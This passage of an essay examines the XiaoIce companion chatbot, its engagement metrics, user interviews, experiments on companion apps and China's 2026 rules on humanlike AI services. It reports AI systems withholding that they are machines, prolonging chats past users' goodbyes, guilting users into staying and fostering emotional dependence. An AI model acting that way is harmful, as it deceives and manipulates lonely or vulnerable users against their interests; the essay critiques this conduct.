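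Averaging over months is a good way to discourage tricks that annoy people, though the engineers weren't always consistent. They report the gain from the extra reply generators after only two weeks, and when XiaoIce has no suitable reply it may say "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which is much the same trick. Averaging also doesn't guard against tricks that people like. If a chatbot made its users emotionally dependent, they would talk for longer and keep coming back, so both measures would rise for as long as the dependence lasted.

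To detect this, the engineers would have had to measure something about the users, such as their sleep, their loneliness or how often they saw friends. They asked users for feedback when testing new features, but the paper doesn't report the answers. "Comforting Me for 33 Days" would have been an obvious place to start. Extremely negative messages had triggered it in more than 50 million sessions. The paper cites this number as a sign of its popularity, but doesn't report whether anyone felt better after the 33 days.

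### The ethics section and the sample conversations

The first version of the paper, from December 2018, called for ethical guidelines in a closing paragraph but had no section on ethics. The revision of 14 September 2019 added one, along with the defence against gaming and the live test results. The journal received its revised copy a day later. Its reviewers may well have asked for the ethics section, since the authors thank them for "extremely useful" comments. The section goes much further than Shum's paper of January 2018.

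Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce learns intimate things about people, and that people should always control who else learns these things. A man passed over for promotion might tell his friends but not his co-workers, and certainly not telemarketers. Yet two pages later the authors praise the commercial value of Rinna's coupons, which depended on what people told the chatbot.

The paper says the user should be in control unless the system detects that they may harm themselves or others. If someone starts a long conversation at 2 a.m., XiaoIce can suggest that they go to bed and come back in the morning. The paper also reports a 30-minute timeout on each session, set "for the sake of the user's health", to force people to take small breaks.

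The timeout was a real safeguard that could have lowered XiaoIce's CPS, but the paper doesn't say when it began, how long the breaks lasted or whether people carried on afterwards. The same passage still presents the 29-hour session and a voice call of more than six hours as evidence of success. The journal version adds that the authors had "verified carefully with these users" that no bot was involved. Microsoft had therefore been in touch with the users whose health was most in doubt, but it reported nothing about their health.

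The advice about bedtime also fits poorly with the late-night conversation with the woman waiting for her ride, which the system paper reprints. XiaoIce answers her first good night with "But I am not sleepy yet", then suggests sleep, and they exchange goodbyes. She writes again, and soon says good night a second time, "seriously". XiaoIce answers that it's almost time to say good morning, and two turns later asks whether she sometimes feels lonely. When she says it may be time for bed, XiaoIce asks about something else she said. They part after 31 minutes, so a 30-minute timeout would have taken effect at about the last good night.

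According to the caption, the woman had recently broken up with her boyfriend, and XiaoIce helped her regain her confidence. She says in the printed conversation that she occasionally thinks about her first love, but she doesn't mention a recent break-up. Near the end she remarks that people are sometimes worse than a chatbot, which may have been a joke but is an odd thing to say for someone who has recovered.

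The authors' third concern is that users might become addicted to XiaoIce, whose "perfect" personality is impossible to find in a real person. They propose being honest that "XiaoIce is a machine!" They add that it can never replace a human companion and should help people connect with one another. They also quote Apple's guidelines for Siri, under which an artificial being should not let users believe it is human, even by omission.

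XiaoIce breaks this rule in another of their sample conversations. When a new user asks "Are you human", it replies, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." He then asks if it isn't a chatbot, and it says, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." XiaoIce more or less admits the truth in its second answer, but only after withholding it in the first and offering more conversation as the way to find out. By the 42nd session, he tells XiaoIce not to stay up too late, and it says it will play with its phone for a while.

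Being honest that XiaoIce is a bot might not prevent addiction, because the woman in the late-night conversation says she already knows this and is still glad it is there. If a perfect personality makes people dependent, the direct remedy would be a less perfect one, perhaps with XiaoIce unavailable at times. The authors don't consider this. Their remaining safeguards, such as cleaned databases and hand-written replies to improper messages, deal mainly with offensive language.

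The engineers raise the hardest case, a user who harms herself by "talking only with XiaoIce", but only as a question. Their example of an emotional connection forming over two months is the man who asked whether XiaoIce was human. By session 71, they write, XiaoIce was "his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to". In that session he reports that a woman has just turned him down. XiaoIce says that someone turned it down today too, calls him smart and handsome, and tells him to speak up sooner next time. This is friendly advice and may even have sent him back towards other people. The engineers could have asked him whether he still had anyone else to talk to, but neither of their measures depended on the answer.

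## Users, experiments and Chinese law, 2020 to 2026

Microsoft announced on 13 July 2020 that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company. In an interview that KrASIA translated into English, its chief executive, Li Di, said that Shum had become chairman at Microsoft's invitation. Li wanted to move faster than a team inside a large corporation could. XiaoIce had no sales team of its own, but its commercial revenue had already passed 100 million yuan, about $14.6 million.

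Li also said that the company paid no special attention to monthly or daily active users. This is a little odd, because the system paper, which he co-wrote, used the number of active users as one of its two measures of success. He then defined EQ as the ability to "control the interaction between participants", including the direction of the dialogue, whereas the 2018 paper's definition started with empathy.

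### What users told reporters

Ming Xuan, a young man in northern China with a disability in one leg, messaged XiaoIce when he was about to kill himself after a painful break-up. Five minutes later it replied that it would always be there, and he went home to bed. Two years later, he told Sixth Tone that XiaoIce had saved his life (*The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*, December 2020). He called it his girlfriend, though he still hoped to meet someone else.

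Another user, Liu Taolei, was born with brittle bone disease and began talking to XiaoIce at 16, often late into the night. He called it his first love. Once, when he had not written as usual, XiaoIce messaged him, "Please message me when you're free. I'm very worried." Liu took this as a sign of care, but it was also an effective way to get a teenager to resume chatting.

The following year, Laurie Chen of the news agency AFP interviewed two women who had virtual boyfriends built on XiaoIce. Melissa, a 26-year-old manager in Beijing, found that confiding in hers relieved a lot of pressure and doubted therapy would be worth the price. Laura, a 20-year-old student, had fallen in love with hers and was struggling to break free. He changed the subject whenever she raised her feelings or suggested meeting, and it took her months to realise that he was not a real person. Li told Chen that users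 commonly suspected a human was behind XiaoIce. The system paper had proposed protecting users against addiction by being honest that XiaoIce is a machine, but Laura's experience suggests that the company had not made this clear enough.

Li's general defence was that XiaoIce would not exist if people's social lives were perfect. He told Sixth Tone that the system monitored users for signs of depression and sent supportive messages for several days after a break-up. He said the customisable partners that the company introduced in August 2020 were only meant as a "rebound" for people still looking for a human partner. Although a rebound is supposed to be temporary, the system rewarded users for continuing. Chen reported that they earned points by interacting more, and fans traded tips on reaching the highest "intimacy" level.

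XiaoIce's busiest hours were 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Li saw this as evidence of a need for company, and said that talking to XiaoIce was "always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling". That may be true for people who can't sleep, but some users would presumably have fallen asleep if they had put the phone down.

Privacy worried outsiders more than users. Chen Jing, a digital humanities scholar at Nanjing University, told Sixth Tone that vulnerable people would probably not see the risks of sharing everything with XiaoIce. She said the company thinks "the more you chat, the better", but users give it a lot of power by building a relationship with it. Li replied that XiaoIce stored personal information separately from conversations. This would help if somebody stole the data, but people who confide in a chatbot for years are likely to mention names and places in the conversations themselves.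 The World of Chinese's *Love Bytes* (2021) warned that a leak could be catastrophic.

Liu dismissed such worries as problems for happy people. XiaoIce's fans were much angrier that the company had made it "dumber" with a filter meant mainly to keep it away from sex and politics. One wrote that users had been "used as tools to make her smart" and begged Li not to take XiaoIce away.

These interviews show that comfort and attachment both occur, often in the same person, but not how common either is. Reporters look for striking stories, and someone who chats with XiaoIce for ten minutes a week has little to tell them. The interviews also can't show what would have happened without XiaoIce. Ming may well be right that it saved him, but a friend or a crisis line might have done so too, and reporters could not have interviewed anyone who died despite receiving such a reply.

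### What experiments found

Experiments can address some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six popular companion apps answered 1,200 goodbyes. In roughly four out of ten cases, the app's reply urged the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

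The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Some of the manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral reply did, though the baseline was presumably low because people usually write little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. This is direct evidence against treating a long conversation as proof of value, as Shum and colleagues did in 2018, because the extra messages would have raised CPS without giving users anything they liked.

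The tactics also made participants more inclined to abandon the app, especially if it sounded needy or coercive. XiaoIce's engineers had argued that averaging CPS over months would expose tricks of this kind, and they were probably right about clingy chatbots. It might take much longer to expose a chatbot that ends on a hint of something interesting.

Some results from experiments on loneliness favour the companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not. Over a week, people also felt less lonely after each day's conversation, and feeling heard seemed to be an important reason. These findings support the claim in the XiaoIce papers that a program can provide some of the comfort of company.

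The evidence over longer periods is less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial compared text with two kinds of voice, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. How much people chose to use the chatbot predicted their outcomes better than which version they had. The heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

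Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Microsoft's design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They ran randomised trials with more than 3,500 people, some of whom used the model for a month. Versions that sought a relationship moderately were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health.

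These findings are more consistent than they seem. The favourable study measured how people felt soon after a conversation and compared the companion with alternatives such as watching videos. The month-long trials covered people's lives more generally and mostly compared one way of using a chatbot with another. A chat can easily make someone less lonely for an evening without changing the month that follows, and people tend to judge chatbots by the short-term effect. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an August 2026 analysis, cites a study in which 91.7% of young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful.

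None of these experiments followed people for years, though some of XiaoIce's users had talked to it for that long, and most of the trial participants had not been looking for a companion. The effects on somebody like Ming could be much larger in either direction.

### What the Chinese rules require

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", which took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

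The measures cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and provide "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt as long as they don't involve such interaction. A draft from December 2025 had referred only to emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the draft's scope critical because it could cover either companions alone or virtually all chatbots. The word "sustained" narrows the final version, but nobody has said how many conversations count as sustained.

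Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 extends to product design and bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction.

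Several other duties bear closely on XiaoIce's history:

- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat this prominently if a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch how long they are spending.
- When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by prolonging the interaction.
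- If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need parental consent to offer other such services to children under 14.
- They may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, unless other laws allow it.

The rule on leaving would prohibit many of the chatbot replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and perhaps some of XiaoIce's replies to the woman who kept saying good night. The time reminder is much weaker than the 30-minute timeout Microsoft had described, because it doesn't require a break. XiaoIce's record session of more than 29 hours could have continued through 14 reminders.

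Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment. It covers the number of users, how long they spend on the service and how the provider handles crises, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence. Regulators may therefore, like XiaoIce's engineers, have much more information about how people use a service than about how it affects them. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for a large technology company. The authorities can also order the provider to suspend the service.

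### The companions that disappeared

The largest companies went further than reminders. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's biggest AI apps, announced that they would withdraw features that let users build characters with fixed personalities and ways of speaking. Qwen gave notice on a Saturday that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents the following Friday, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Doubao set 15 July as the date and said users would lose access to the related data after 15 October. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant.

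The measures did not order the withdrawals. They regulate companions for adults and explicitly encourage some uses, including company for the elderly. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily for Cui's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the withdrawals were linked to the agents' long-term memory and set roles, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. With millions of user-made characters to check, the companies may have found it cheaper to remove them all. ByteDance directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers were not connected, and people doubted that the characters they moved would be the same.

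A 24-year-old postgraduate student in Kunming had spent two years talking to a video game character, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood why the company had to follow the rules but objected to how bluntly it handled the shutdown, which she said "effectively ended our relationship".

Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled her agent on a former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the agent exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She described her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past, so she seems to be the kind of person the measures are meant to protect. Losing the agent in the shutdown caused her grief but did not end her dependence. She moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid to create another version of him elsewhere.

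### For and against the rules

The best argument for the measures is that a relationship with a chatbot can do harm even when every message in it is harmless. Chen Zihan argues this in a column for the state newspaper Legal Daily, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026). Earlier Chinese rules dealt with data and then with content, which a company can check one item at a time. Emotional manipulation can build up over months of acceptable messages, so regulators have to look at a product's design and aims. The argument fits XiaoIce well, because no single reply in its published conversations is alarming and the worry is about a system tuned to keep people talking.

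The government's supporters also point to children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. That figure is worrying, but a single survey can't show whether chatbots made these children withdraw or attracted those who already had. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) said that several suicides in the United States by young people who had talked to chatbots probably influenced the regulators too.

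Critics mostly accept the aim of regulation but doubt the method. People can become attached even to a writing assistant that wasn't sold as a companion. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), written for Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying asks whether it makes sense to regulate by type of service when general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also create dependence. She cites a review of 71 news reports that described 36 mental health crises linked to generative AI chatbots, including suicides.

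The measures also single out the young and the old, although many of the people in distress are neither. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin propose taking users' mental condition into account. This would cover adults like Ming, but a provider would have to find out who is mentally unwell, which creates a privacy problem.

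Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, warned in the People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has done its duty. He said in Zhong's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) that what matters is whether the design encourages people to keep interacting and deepens their dependence. Article 10 would allow regulators to ask that question, but a forbidden goal is much harder to prove than a missing pop-up, because a company is unlikely to write down that it wants dependent users and will instead write that it wants engaged ones, as Microsoft did.

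The rules also raise the question of who should decide whether adults can have these relationships. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend, told the Associated Press that it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents". Adults make many choices that are bad for them, and some of these relationships were probably good. The measures that protect users from manipulation also forbid AI companions from generating content that departs from "core socialist values", a restriction unrelated to dependence.

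The duties to let people leave and to help in a crisis seem well worth having, and neither would have required anyone to delete a companion. The abrupt shutdowns are harder to defend. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to save memories, move their characters and mourn. The measures require providers to announce a closure in advance if they can, but set no minimum notice period.

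### Li Di's later view

Li Di left XiaoIce in 2024 and founded a new company, Nextie, at the end of 2025. On 17 September 2026 the company began testing a product in which several AI agents work together. The agents may refuse the user's requests or compete with one another. In an interview published that day, Phoenix's *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), Li said that emotional companionship had never been a separate thing. He argued that using EQ to build a virtual boyfriend for chatting was thinking too small, because EQ should go into everything.

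In 2020 he had described XiaoIce as deliberately "useless", with conversation first and work second, and his company had been selling virtual boyfriends and girlfriends. He has since become more critical of user counts, saying that counting daily users is worthless in the age of large models and that companies should compare what they spend on computing with what they earn. This comparison would discourage a company from prolonging chats that bring in no money, but it wouldn't show whether users were better off.

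Li objects to companion products because he finds them too limited, and he did not present this as a concession to people who worry about dependence. If products develop as he wants, the emotional skills that Microsoft developed for XiaoIce will appear in assistants, tutors and office software. The Chinese measures apply to such products only once the emotional interaction becomes "sustained".
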